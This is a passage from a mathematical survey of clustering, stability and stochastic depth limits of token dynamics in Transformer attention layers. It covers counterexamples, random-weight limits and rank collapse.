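$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sin\theta\;\frac{8+5\cos\theta\,e^{k\sin^2\theta}}{1+e^{k\sin^2\theta}},\qquad k=\tfrac{25}{9}\ln2.$$

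Differentiating at the equilibrium gives $\tfrac65-\tfrac{64}{15}\ln2\approx-1.76$. The first token does not depend on the second, so these are the two eigenvalues of the linearised system. Both are negative, so every starting point close enough to the equilibrium converges to it.

The equilibrium is stable because the second token's attention to itself changes with its position. If the token moves towards $(-1,0)$, its score with itself falls, the first token's share of attention grows, and the first token pulls it back. If it moves the other way, its attention to itself grows, and its own value vector pushes it back towards $(-1,0)$. The point $(-1,0)$ is unstable here, with eigenvalue $+1.5$.

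Yi proves that the equilibrium exists and is stable, but estimates the size of the region of starting points that lead to it numerically. Of 20,000 simulated runs from random starts, 38.05% ended with the second token at $(-\tfrac45,\tfrac35)$ or in a mirror image of this arrangement.

The counterexample also works with $Q=K$ invertible, with more tokens, and in any dimension if the extra eigenvalues lie between 0 and 3. The arrangement also attracts tokens when each layer adds $\eta$ times the attention output and then normalizes, for any step size $\eta$. At $\eta=1$, each layer multiplies a small error in the first token by $1-\tfrac59\approx0.44$, and an error in the second token's own position by $1-\tfrac{1.76}{3}\approx0.41$. Tokens that start near the arrangement therefore nearly reach it within a few layers, so this limit matters for networks of ordinary depth. The counterexample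 needs normalization, because without it the tokens would grow, and their scores would drive the attention weights towards 0 and 1 and destroy the balance.

Yi proves that with three tokens, the same $V$ and a different score matrix, three clusters at least 90 degrees apart can be stable. In simulations, the tokens ended in three different directions for 20% of random starts.

### How much of the first conjecture remains

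For $V=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda,\mu)$ with $\lambda>\mu>0$ and $A=\mathrm{diag}(a,b)$ with $a\ge0$, Yi finds that a stable position off the axis exists for some choice of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ if and only if $b-a>(1+a)/2$. The scores must therefore favour the second direction over the leading one by a definite margin. For $V=\mathrm{diag}(8,3)$ and $a=0$, a stable position off the axis requires $b>1.53$, and the counterexample has $b=1.93$.

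Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, prove a partial positive result for symmetric $V$ with fixed eigenvectors and a positive top eigenvalue in the limit. They also require that $Q^\top K$ not mix $\xi$ with the other directions, and that its weight on those directions be less than its weight on $\xi$ plus $1/(2\beta)$. Then, if all earlier tokens have converged to $\xi$ or $-\xi$, the next token comes arbitrarily close to one of these two points again and again, except on one trajectory. The theorem assumes that the earlier tokens converge but doesn't prove that the next one does, so one cannot simply apply it to one token after another.

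Their abstract gives a positive top eigenvalue as the condition for two clusters, but Yi's example shows that this condition is too broad. The margin $1/(2\beta)$ is the best possible constant, because for every larger margin Yi finds matrices with a stable position off the axis. Two clusters also appear without these conditions in some simulations. Nguyen and colleagues ran 64 tokens on a circle through 5,000 identical layers with four query heads and random weights, and the tokens gathered near two opposite points.

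### When the top eigenvalue repeats

If $V$ has a second direction with eigenvalue 8, the counterexample breaks down. Suppose that the second token has a small component $z$ along an extra direction with eigenvalue $\nu$ and zero scores. Its attention to itself, with weight $\tfrac23$, adds $\tfrac23\nu z$, and the projection onto the sphere removes $2z$. So

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\tfrac23(\nu-3)\,z.$$

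For $\nu=8$ the component grows at rate $10/3$ and the token escapes. Escape does not require an exact repeat, since any $\nu>3$ is enough.

Yi proves that under the conditions of Conjecture 2 every equilibrium other than a single cluster is unstable, for any score matrix and any number of tokens. That does not settle the conjecture, because a flow without an energy need not approach an equilibrium at all. Yi proves convergence to a single cluster from almost every start in two cases:

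- The number of tokens is at most the number of times the top eigenvalue repeats.
- Only one direction lies outside the top eigenspace, and $V$ is symmetric.

The general case is open. The first case covers short inputs only, unless the eigenvalue repeats hundreds of times.

### Flows that never settle

When $V$ has complex eigenvalues, tokens can merge without coming to rest. If all tokens coincide at $x$, the attention weights no longer matter and $dx/dt=P_x(Vx)$. The point $x$ is stationary only if it is a real eigenvector of $V$. In the plane, a matrix with eigenvalues $a\pm i\kappa$ and $\kappa>0$ has no real eigenvectors, so the merged tokens circle forever with period $2\pi/\kappa$.

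Mireles James proves that for three tokens this periodic motion attracts nearby trajectories if $a>0$ and repels them if $a<0$, whatever $Q$, $K$ and $\beta$ are. With $a=0.2$ and $\kappa=2.3$, the cluster completes a cycle every 2.7 units of time, and each cycle multiplies small separations between tokens by 0.58. The tokens cluster, but a flow with such a cycle has no energy that strictly increases or strictly decreases along every moving trajectory.

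When $a$ is slightly negative, the merged state repels the tokens and their motion becomes more complicated. The results for this case are all numerical. With $a=-0.05$ and a fixed, non-symmetric score matrix, Mireles James finds motion on what looks like a torus at $\beta=0.1$, an attracting periodic orbit at $\beta=0.55$, and signs of chaos at $\beta=1.25$. The evidence for chaos is a positive largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.11. This exponent is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, so a tiny difference grows about 14-fold over 24 units of time and about 700-fold over 60. At step size 1, a stack of ordinary depth would amplify small differences moderately but would be too shallow to show the attractor's long-run behaviour.

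The 60-token example consists of 20 copies of this three-token system. One attention head acts within each group of three, and a second, with a weight of 0.1, acts between groups. In two runs from different starts, 26 of the 40 computed exponents exceeded 0.01, compared with 20 without coupling between groups. The result also depends on how the groups interact. In a nine-token system with one chaotic group and two periodic ones, separate heads gave three exponents above 0.01, but a single head with one softmax over all tokens gave none. The masks here only separate groups, so the experiments do not show whether a causal mask permits chaos.

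In *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*, Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026) study a simpler kind of attention, which uses the score itself instead of its exponential, with tokens on a circle. For infinitely many tokens that start from a special family of distributions, they prove that some matrices make the tokens cluster without converging, while others prevent both. With $V=I$, the tokens cluster and converge for a broad class of score matrices. Their simulations with softmax attention show similar behaviour.

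### Several heads

Each head has its own softmax denominator. With one head, the denominator only changes a token's speed, but with several it can change the direction. Take two heads on the circle, the first using $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ as both its score and value matrix and the second using $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. Let all tokens coincide at $x=(a,b)$, 30 degrees from the horizontal axis. With the softmax, the heads return $(a,0)$ and $(0,b)$, which add up to $x$, so the cluster stays where it is. Without the denominators, these outputs are multiplied by $e^{0.75\beta}$ and $e^{0.25\beta}$, and the cluster slides towards the horizontal axis.

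*Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Pendharkar, 2026) proves that, for the flow without denominators, the sum of the heads' energies never falls if each head's score matrix is symmetric and equals its value matrix. The energy of an individual head can fall, even when the heads act on perpendicular subspaces, because the projection onto the sphere mixes their outputs. The result still holds if the score and value matrices differ slightly, up to a threshold that depends on how fast the tokens are moving. It does not cover ordinary attention with one softmax per head.

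Pendharkar leaves open whether every stable arrangement is a single cluster. The two heads above give a counterexample in the flow without denominators. At $\beta=3$, a direct calculation shows that an arrangement with half the tokens 3.7 degrees above the horizontal axis and the other half 3.7 degrees to the right of the vertical axis is stationary and stable. With the softmax restored, two such groups always move towards each other and merge halfway. Results for the simpler flow therefore do not carry over to the softmax flow with several heads as they do with one.

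### Positional encoding

Without a mask or positional encoding, attention ignores the order of the tokens. An absolute encoding adds a position-dependent vector to each input token. This changes the starting points but not the equation, so theorems about almost every starting point still apply. Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The score matrix for each pair of tokens then depends on the distance between them in the text.

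This removes the energy, which exists only when every pair's score matrix equals $V$. Merging still holds for $V=I$, because the hemisphere proof uses only the positivity of the weights. Karagodin and colleagues note that their proof for causal attention needs only positive, smoothly varying weight functions.

### Feed-forward blocks

Geshkovski and colleagues simulated a feed-forward network applied to the attention output. With one activation function, the rescaled tokens approached three hyperplanes, and in two other cases they collapsed to the origin. This is weak evidence that clustering persists with feed-forward blocks, because the network in their equation acts on differences between tokens, so merged tokens automatically stop moving. In a Transformer, the block acts on the token itself.

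A small calculation shows what this can change. Add to the attention flow on the circle a block that maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,mx_2)$ with $m>0$, which a two-unit network computes exactly. It pushes each token towards the vertical axis. Place one token at $(0,1)$ and the other at $(0,-1)$. Each gives the other a weight of $w=1/(1+e^{2\beta})$. If both tilt by a small angle towards the same side, attention increases the tilt at rate $2w$ and the block reduces it at rate $m$. The two tokens therefore stay apart stably when

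$$m>\frac{2}{1+e^{2\beta}}.$$

The threshold is 1 at $\beta=0$, 0.24 at $\beta=1$ and 0.005 at $\beta=3$. Under attention alone, the same arrangement is unstable and the tokens merge. So when attention is sharp, even a weak feed-forward block can keep two opposite tokens from merging. It can't separate tokens that coincide exactly, because it gives them the same output.

There are few general theorems, and Álvarez-López and colleagues' bound on heavy clusters applies only to tokens that repel one another. Karagodin and colleagues list the feed-forward block among the main omissions of their model.

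### Which clustering claims need special matrices

| Claim | Proved for | Known to fail for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one hemisphere merge | $V=I$, any bounded $Q$ and $K$ | $V=-I$ |
| All tokens merge from almost every start, full attention | Tied weights with $V=Q^\top K$ symmetric and a suitable top eigenvalue repeated at least three times | $V=Q^\top K=-I$ |
| Causal tokens merge from almost every start | $V=I$, any constant $Q$ and $K$; some cases of a repeated top eigenvalue | $V=\mathrm{diag}(8,3)$ |
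| Causal tokens end at $\xi$ or $-\xi$ | No general class; a weaker statement under conditions on $Q^\top K$ | $V=\mathrm{diag}(8,3)$ with Yi's scores |
| The flow comes to rest | Tied weights with $V=Q^\top K$ symmetric | $V$ with complex eigenvalues |

The result in the first row is the most robust. The argument that no token leaves the hemisphere still holds if $Q$ and $K$ change from layer to layer, if a mask removes some tokens, or if there are several heads whose value matrices are positive multiples of the identity. It therefore puts few restrictions on the queries and keys, but it does restrict the value matrix.

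If the value matrix also varies with depth, tokens face a moving boundary between the region that flows to $\xi$ and the region that flows to $-\xi$. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(1-x^2)(x-r(t)),$$

where $x$ is the component along $\xi$ and $r(t)$ is the boundary. They suggest that a fast-moving boundary traps the token between the poles. The equation permits this for at most one starting point. In the variable $y=\operatorname{artanh}x$ it becomes $dy/dt=\tanh y-r(t)$, so the gap between any two solutions grows, and both cannot stay in the interior. A trap that catches many tokens needs something like Yi's position-dependent scores.

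No single head of a standard Transformer can have the identity as its value matrix because, as Yi points out, a head's value map has rank at most the head's dimension. In the original Transformer, each head has dimension 64 and tokens have 512 entries, so at least 448 eigenvalues of each head's value map are zero. Several heads can add up to the identity, as the two heads on the circle do, but only if training happens to produce such weights.

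## Limits for layers with random weights

Before training, each layer moves the tokens in a direction unrelated to that of the previous layer. At step size $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, these moves average out as $L$ grows, so in the limit an untrained stack does not move its tokens. At the larger step size $1/\sqrt L$, the tokens still move in the limit, and a different kind of equation describes their motion.

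### Drift and noise

Suppose that layer $k$ adds $\gamma(b+\xi_k)$ to a number. The drift $b$ is the same in every layer, and $\xi_k$ is a fresh random term with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. After $L$ layers the drift has contributed $\gamma Lb$, while the random terms partly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of only $\gamma\sqrt L\,s$. For 100 layers with $b=s=1$:

| Step size $\gamma$ | Total drift | Standard deviation of total noise |
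|---|---|---|
| $1/L=0.01$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| $1/\sqrt L=0.1$ | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

With $\gamma=1/L$, only the drift remains as the depth grows, so the limit is $dx/dt=b$. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt L$, the drift grows without bound, so a limit exists only if $b=0$, as it is for weights with mean zero. The limit is then the stochastic differential equation $dx=s\,dB$, where $B$ is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a time $h$ is normally distributed with variance $h$.

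A layer applies the same random matrices to every token, so the tokens share one source of noise. Two tokens at the same point get the same update and stay together. Earlier models gave each token its own noise, which separates merged tokens, but Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* that such noise does not follow from how Transformers work.

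Normalization adds a further term. If a token $x$ has length 1 and a layer adds a small perpendicular update $w$, the new length is about $1+|w|^2/2$ by Pythagoras, so normalization shrinks the component along $x$ by about $|w|^2/2$. When the updates are of order $1/L$, these corrections sum to order $1/L$ over $L$ layers and vanish as $L$ grows, but when the updates are of order $1/\sqrt L$, the sum stays of order 1.

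If the entries of $V$ have variance $\sigma^2$ and the softmax average is $a$, then $Va$ has $d-1$ components at right angles to $x$, each with variance $\sigma^2|a|^2$. The limiting equation therefore contains the drift $-\tfrac{d-1}{2}\sigma^2|a|^2x$, known as an Itô correction, which keeps the tokens on the sphere. Fedorov and colleagues give the example of a point that starts on a circle and moves by tangential noise of strength 1. Without the correction, its squared length grows at rate 1.

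### Why random layers still draw tokens together

At $\beta=0$, attention gives every token the same vector, the average $m$ of all tokens. A layer with step size $\eta$ then adds $\eta Vm$ to each of them. Suppose that the entries of $V$ have variance $1/d$, a common choice, and that $d$ is large. Then $Vm$ is about as long as $m$ and nearly at right angles to every token. Let $u=|m|^2$, which is the average cosine over all pairs, including each token with itself. After normalization,

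$$u_{\text{new}}=\frac{u+\eta^2u}{1+\eta^2u},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{u_{\text{new}}}{1-u_{\text{new}}}=(1+\eta^2)\,\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Each layer multiplies the ratio $u/(1-u)$ by $1+\eta^2$, where $u$ is the average cosine and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=1$ the ratio doubles in every layer, and an average cosine of 0.1 rises to 0.99 in ten layers. With $\eta=1/\sqrt L$ the whole stack of $L$ layers multiplies the ratio by at most $e$, so the cosine rises from 0.1 to at most 0.23, however deep the network is.

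*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general version for untrained networks. Scaling the layers by $1/\sqrt L$ approximately preserves the lengths of the tokens and their inner products. Without the scaling, the cosines between tokens converge to 1, which is called rank collapse. Fedorov and colleagues note that partial clustering remained in those experiments even with the scaling, as the factor $e$ suggests.

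### When every matrix is random

Koubbi and colleagues study attention layers in which every head of every layer draws its own score matrix $A$ and value matrix $V$. Each layer averages over $H$ heads, multiplies by $\eta$, and normalizes. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of one head's output, the noise accumulated over the stack has variance of order $\eta^2L\sigma^2/H$. This number determines the limit:

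| Accumulated variance | Limit | Example with fixed $H$ and $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to 0 (ballistic) | Ordinary differential equation | $\eta=1/L$ |
| Stays of order 1 (diffusive) | Stochastic differential equation | $\eta=1/\sqrt L$ with mean-zero weights |
| Grows (super-diffusive) | Noise dominates | $\eta=L^{-0.4}$ with mean-zero weights |

Their main theorem compares the stack with the limiting equation through the expected value of a smooth function of the token positions. With $t=\eta L$ and $\alpha=\eta\sigma^2/H$, the two expected values differ by at most

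$$C\,e^{Ct}\,\eta\,(t+1)\max(1,\alpha).$$

The bound applies to averages over random draws of the weights, not to the path of the tokens in one network. Like the other exponential bounds, it needs a horizon $t$ that stays bounded or grows very slowly. The conditions in the corollary for the ballistic regime also allow $\eta=L^{-0.6}$, but then $t=L^{0.4}$ and the exponential grows faster than everything else in the bound.

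For Gaussian weights with mean zero, the drift vanishes and the exponent becomes $Ct\alpha$, which stays bounded in the diffusive regime. The error at $\eta=1/\sqrt L$ is then of order $1/\sqrt L$. For 64 layers and one head, this is about 0.14 before multiplying by a constant that depends on $\beta$. One of the estimates used to derive this constant grows like $\beta^{10}$, so the guarantee is weak when attention is sharp.

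Koubbi and colleagues proved, in two settings with Gaussian weights, that tokens can still cluster when all the layers differ. They had expected that clustering might fail. For $\beta$ up to order $1/\sqrt d$, the average cosine $u$ follows $du/dt=u(1-u)$, with time measured by the accumulated variance, and tends to 1. This equation is the continuous form of the ratio rule above.

In the other setting, all pairs start with the same cosine $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ need not be small. In high dimension the cosines stay close to a solution of

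$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=(1-\rho)(\rho+g-\rho f).$$

Here $f$ is the expected sum of one token's squared attention weights, and $g$ measures how much the weights of two tokens overlap. The right-hand side is positive, so $\rho$ rises to 1. With 1,000 tokens and $\rho=0.5$, $\rho$ rises at a rate of about 0.25 when attention is uniform. The rate is only 0.0005 when each token attends to a single random token, because two tokens then rarely receive the same vector.

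The same $\beta$ has a different effect here than in the attention flow. With the usual initial scale, a random score matrix gives a pair of tokens a score of about $\beta/\sqrt d$, and a token's score with itself is no larger. At $\beta=5$ and $d=4{,}096$, the scores are about 0.08, so attention is almost uniform. The long-lived groups in the attention flow depend on tokens attending much more strongly to themselves and their neighbours than to other tokens, which doesn't happen with random queries and keys.

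Koubbi and colleagues also consider infinitely many tokens with $\beta$ much larger than $d^2$. The cosine between two tokens then barely changes until time $d$, after which it follows

$$du=-u(1-u^2)\,dt+\sqrt2\,(1-u^2)\,dB$$

in units of $d$, and ends at 1 or −1. The slow start is plausible, but this long-run statement conflicts with an assumption of the theorem. The assumption keeps the density of tokens below a bound that does not depend on $d$, at all times. In high dimension, two tokens drawn from such a density are nearly at right angles, so their cosine could not move far from 0.

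### Two tokens with random value matrices

Fedorov and colleagues obtain the same equation without that assumption. In their model, only the value matrices are random. The query and key matrices are the same in all layers, the step size is $1/\sqrt L$, and each layer normalizes its output. They prove that the stack converges in distribution to a stochastic equation for any bounded distribution of the entries with mean zero and fixed variance, but they do not give a convergence rate.

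For two tokens with $Q^\top K=I$, they prove that the tokens end either together or at opposite points of the sphere. Ending together always has positive probability. Ending opposite has positive probability exactly when

$$d-2<\cosh(2\beta).$$

The condition comes from the behaviour of two tokens that are almost opposite. Let $z$ be their cosine and $\varepsilon=1+z$ the small remaining gap, with time measured so that $\sigma=1$. For small $\varepsilon$, their equation reduces to

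$$d\varepsilon=\frac{d-2+\cosh2\beta}{\cosh^2\beta}\,\varepsilon\,dt+\frac{2\sqrt{\cosh2\beta}}{\cosh\beta}\,\varepsilon\,dB.$$

The drift enlarges the gap on average, but noise proportional to the gap can still make it shrink along a typical path. For example, multiplying a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability leaves its average unchanged, yet one step of each leaves 75% of the number. In the equation, the logarithm of $\varepsilon$ grows at the drift rate minus half the variance rate, which is $(d-2-\cosh2\beta)/\cosh^2\beta$. When this is negative, the opposite arrangement attracts. Near $z=1$, the corresponding rate for the gap $1-z$ is $-(d-1)$, so the merged arrangement always attracts.

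The threshold is $\beta=0.66$ for $d=4$, 1.38 for $d=10$ and 4.5 for $d=4{,}096$. Above it, opposite tokens are possible but may be rare. For $d=4{,}096$ and tokens that start at right angles, numerical integration of the full equation gives a probability of opposite tokens of about 0.1% at $\beta=6$ and 11% at $\beta=9$.

As $\beta$ grows further, each token attends only to itself, and the cosine $u$ follows the equation that Koubbi and colleagues found. In that equation $\arcsin u$ has no drift, so its mean stays constant as it moves between −90° and 90°. Two tokens that start at an angle $\varphi$ therefore end up pointing in opposite directions with probability $\varphi/180°$, which is one half for tokens at right angles.

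Fedorov and colleagues simulated 40,000 pairs for each setting with $d$ between 4 and 10. Opposite pairs appeared close to the predicted threshold. The simulations ran for 50,000 layers, with 100 layers per unit of time up to time 500. A network with step size $1/\sqrt L$ covers one unit of time, whatever its depth. If the entries of $V$ also have variance $1/d$, sharp attention changes the cosine of two tokens at right angles by about $\sqrt{2/d}$ over the whole stack, or 0.02 for $d=4{,}096$. The endpoints therefore describe networks far deeper than those in use.

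Opposite pairs also formed in simulations with more than two tokens, but no theorem covers that case. With 50 tokens and $\beta=4.5$, the random model settled much faster than the flow with identity matrices and showed no metastable groups. In the attention flow, groups last because sharp attention removes the pull between them, but a random value matrix still turns every group, however sharp attention is.

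### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Fedorov and colleagues also tested whether the initial value matrices affect training. They used an image classifier with 128 single-head attention layers, vectors of 96 entries and no feed-forward blocks. All layers shared one trainable query matrix and one trainable key matrix. In one version every value matrix started as the identity, and in the other each layer started with its own random Gaussian matrix, whose entries had standard deviation 1. They trained each version on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with five random seeds. The random start gave higher validation accuracy. They plot the accuracy curves but do not state the size of the gap.

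The result supports random initialization for this architecture, but it does not show that less merging was the reason. With identity matrices, 128 steps of size $1/\sqrt{128}$ cover about 11 units of flow time, enough to merge tokens at moderate $\beta$. The random version may merge them too, because its matrices are large. Once the tokens are close, each layer's update has a squared length of about $96/128=0.75$. If attention is nearly uniform, the ratio $u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the average cosine, grows by a factor of up to 1.75 per layer. At that maximum rate, $u$ rises from 0.1 to 0.99 in a little over 12 layers.

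The two versions differ in more than randomness, since one starts with identical layers and the other with independent ones. A run with one random value matrix shared by all layers would have separated the effect of randomness from the effect of independence between layers.

### Synchronization by random feed-forward blocks

Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026) put the randomness in the feed-forward blocks instead (*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*). Attention uses the same matrices in every layer and has step size $T/L$, while each feed-forward block has fresh random weights and step size $\sqrt{T/L}$. In the limit, attention supplies the drift and the feed-forward blocks supply noise that is common to all tokens. Koubbi and colleagues expected such a noise term in their own model but did not prove that it appears.

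Their convergence theorem follows individual paths. If the blocks have $m$ hidden units, one can construct the network and the limit together so that the mean squared distance between their tokens is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log L}{L}+\frac1m.$$

The constant grows like $e^{cT^2}$ and depends on the number of tokens. For smooth activation functions, a bound holds without that dependence, but with $1/m$ replaced by the larger $m^{-1/4}$.

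They then show that the noise alone can merge the tokens, an effect known as synchronization by noise. Each token by itself wanders randomly over the sphere, but all of them follow the same random pushes and come together. For blocks with the ReLU activation $\max(0,x)$, the distance between two nearby tokens changes at the long-run exponential rate

$$\lambda_1=-\frac1{2d}-\frac{(d-1)(\sigma_U^2+2\sigma_W^2)}4,$$

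where $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$ are the variances of the inner and outer biases. Without biases and with $d=4{,}096$, the rate is $-1/8{,}192$, far too slow to matter. With both variances equal to $1/d$, it is about −0.75. An outer bias adds the same vector to every token, just as attention does at $\beta=0$.

Agazzi and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens, the expected shortfall of the interaction energy decays exponentially under two conditions. The first concerns the random blocks. ReLU blocks without biases fail it, but for $d=4{,}096$ a bias variance of about $10^{-7}$ is enough to meet it. The second is that attention must not raise the shortfall faster than the noise reduces it, which holds for the identity matrices of the attention flow. The decay then occurs from every starting arrangement, including groups that attention alone would preserve for a very long time,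 but its rate depends on $\beta$ and may be small.

The blocks must also not be odd functions, that is, functions with $G(-x)=-G(x)$, because an odd block pushes opposite tokens in opposite directions and so keeps them opposite. In a simulation without attention or biases, 64 tokens on the sphere in four dimensions moved towards one cluster with ReLU blocks and towards two opposite clusters with tanh blocks, which are odd.

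Engel and Shalova (2026), in *Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere*, proved the two-point outcome for layers that multiply each token by a random symmetric matrix. Shalova (2026), in *Random Quadratic Form with random forcing*, added random biases of relative size $\gamma$. However small $\gamma$ is, the two groups eventually merge, at a rate of about $\gamma^2(d-1)/2$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $d=4$, merging takes about 67 units of time, while the two opposite groups form within a few units.

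### How the results fit together

| | Koubbi and colleagues | Fedorov and colleagues | Agazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in each layer | Queries, keys and values | Values | Feed-forward blocks |
| Same in each layer | Nothing | Queries and keys | All attention matrices |
| Step size | $\eta$, with noise reduced by $H$ heads | $1/\sqrt L$ | $T/L$ for attention, $\sqrt{T/L}$ for feed-forward blocks |
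| Tokens in the clustering theorem | Any number, in two special settings | Two | Any number |
| Outcome | Cosines rise towards 1 | Together or opposite | One cluster under the stated conditions |

Fedorov and colleagues write that noise prevents collapse to a single cluster, while the other two papers find that noise can cause it, and both statements are correct for their models. When all tokens receive nearly the same push, as with uniform attention or biases, they merge. When the push at one point is the reverse of the push at the opposite point, as with very sharp attention or odd blocks, pairs of opposite tokens can persist. In a real untrained network, the outcome depends on which kind of push is larger.

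### What carries over to trained networks

Gradient updates correlate the layers, so they are exactly independent only before training. Koubbi and colleagues still argue that their limit supports modeling trained Transformers with tied weights. In the ballistic regime the limiting velocity is the same at every depth, but only if the weights of all layers come from one distribution, which training does not guarantee.

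The average velocity also differs from the velocity of one head with average weights. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 3, 0 and 0 in half of the draws and −3, 0 and 0 in the other half. The first token's average attention weight is 0.47, whereas the average scores would give it 1/3. A tied model would therefore need many heads to reproduce the limit.

Fedorov and colleagues cite evidence from residual networks that training adds a component that varies little between neighbouring layers. They model this by keeping the identity value matrix and randomizing its size, so each layer adds $1/L+\varepsilon v/\sqrt L$ times the attention output, where $v$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. With two tokens and no softmax denominator in the attention, the tokens merge if $\varepsilon^2<2e^{-\beta}$ and end up opposite each other if $\varepsilon^2>2e^{-\beta}$. At $\beta=5$,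 noise of size $\varepsilon=0.12$ is enough to keep them apart.

This sensitivity comes from the missing softmax denominator, without which the attention output can grow like $e^\beta$. If we repeat the calculation with the softmax, the opposite arrangement attracts only if $\varepsilon^2>1+e^{-2\beta}$, so $\varepsilon$ must exceed 1 however sharp attention is. If the shared component is stronger than the noise after training, two tokens merge in this model, as they do in the attention flow.

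Random feed-forward blocks also describe trained ones poorly. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) uses the limit of Agazzi and colleagues to interpret feed-forward blocks as the noise in a sampling algorithm, but calls this interpretation heuristic because trained weights are not random. Agazzi and colleagues present their pathwise convergence as preparation for a theory of training, which would have to follow the same network as its weights change.

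## Theorems about the layer map at a finite step size

The limits above replace a stack of layers with an ordinary or stochastic differential equation. One can also keep the layer as a map that sends the tokens to new positions and study what happens when a network applies it many times. The step size then doesn't have to shrink, although the theorems require other assumptions.

### Rank collapse in pure attention

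An early result of this kind, which predates the attention flow, is in *Attention is not all you need*. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) removed the residual connections and the feed-forward blocks, so that each layer replaces a token with its attention output instead of adding the output to it. They proved that tokens that start close enough together converge to the same vector doubly exponentially fast in the number of layers. This is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

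To see the mechanism, write token $i$ as $x+z_i$, where $x$ is a common vector and $z_i$ a small deviation. Softmax ignores any part of the score that is the same for all $j$. What remains of the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $\langle Qx,Kz_j\rangle$, which is the same for every $i$, and $\langle Qz_i,Kz_j\rangle$, which is a product of two small deviations. The attention weights of two tokens therefore differ only to second order. Those weights multiply the deviations $z_j$, because the common part $x$ comes out the same whatever the weights are. So the outputs differ only to third order, and the size $r$ of the deviations obeys

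$$r_{\text{new}}\le c\,r^3,$$

where $c$ grows with the weight matrices and the number of heads. In other words, each layer cubes the quantity $\sqrt c\,r$. If it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.73, 0.39, 0.058 and 0.0002 in four layers. The bound gives no information if the quantity starts above 1, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse well beyond the range that it covers.

A residual connection adds $z_i$ back to the output, so each token keeps its own deviation and the cubing disappears. Dong and colleagues describe this by expanding the network into paths that, at each layer, either pass through an attention head or skip the layer. With 12 layers and one head there are 4,096 paths, one of which skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged. They prove only the weak result that some weights, such as value matrices equal to zero, prevent collapse, and they leave a tight lower bound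 on the deviations as an open problem. In the attention flow, other weights still merge the tokens despite the residual connection.

Feed-forward blocks that stretch distances slow the collapse, because $c$ is multiplied by the largest factor by which a block can stretch them. Dong and colleagues conclude that normalization does not help, because rescaling cannot raise the rank of a matrix.

### Equilibria of the normalized residual layer

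Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, keeps the residual connection and studies

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{x_i+\eta V\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{\left|x_i+\eta V\sum_j w_{ij}x_j\right|},$$

with tied weights, one head, full attention and no feed-forward block. He assumes that $V$ is symmetric and invertible, with a largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ that is positive and simple. An arrangement can stay fixed only if each token's attention output is zero or parallel to the token, which gives four classes:

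- **Consensus:** all tokens equal the same eigenvector of $V$.
- **Bipartite consensus:** some tokens equal an eigenvector and the rest equal its negative.
- **Polygonal equilibria:** the attention output of every token is zero.
- **Clustering equilibria:** each token's output is parallel to that token, but the tokens need not be eigenvectors. Yi's causal counterexample, which persists at every step size, has this form.

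The flow has the same classes, but a layer, unlike the flow, can overshoot. If an eigenvalue $\lambda$ is below $-1/\eta$, then $1+\eta\lambda<0$, and a token on its eigenvector flips to the opposite point in every layer.

To test whether consensus at an eigenvector $v_k$ is stable, write each token as $v_k+z_i$ again. The weights are all $1/n$ to leading order, so

$$z_i^{\text{new}}\approx\frac{z_i+\eta V\bar z}{|1+\eta\lambda_k|}$$

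up to a sign, where $\bar z$ is the average deviation. Differences between tokens shrink or grow by the factor $1/|1+\eta\lambda_k|$. The component of the average along another eigenvector $v_h$ changes by the factor $(1+\eta\lambda_h)/|1+\eta\lambda_k|$. The query and key matrices do not appear at all.

Once the tokens have merged, a layer multiplies them by $I+\eta V$ and normalizes. This is the power method, which finds the eigenvector with the largest $|1+\eta\lambda|$. For small $\eta$, that is the eigenvector $v_1$ of the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, even if a negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. Altafini proves that consensus at $v_1$ is stable and consensus at every other eigenvector is unstable. If the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ satisfies $-\lambda_d>\lambda_1$, he also requires $\eta<2/|\lambda_1+\lambda_d|$.

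### A worked example

Take $V=\mathrm{diag}(1,-3)$. The flow with this matrix draws merged tokens to $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ from almost every start. The layer does so only if $\eta<2/|1-3|=1$:

| Step size $\eta$ | Factor for differences, $1/(1+\eta)$ | Factor for the average, $(1-3\eta)/(1+\eta)$ | Merged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | Approach $(\pm1,0)$ |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | Approach $(\pm1,0)$, alternating sides |
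| 1 | 0.50 | −1 | Jump between $(a,b)$ and $(a,-b)$ forever |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | −1.40 | Flip between $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ |

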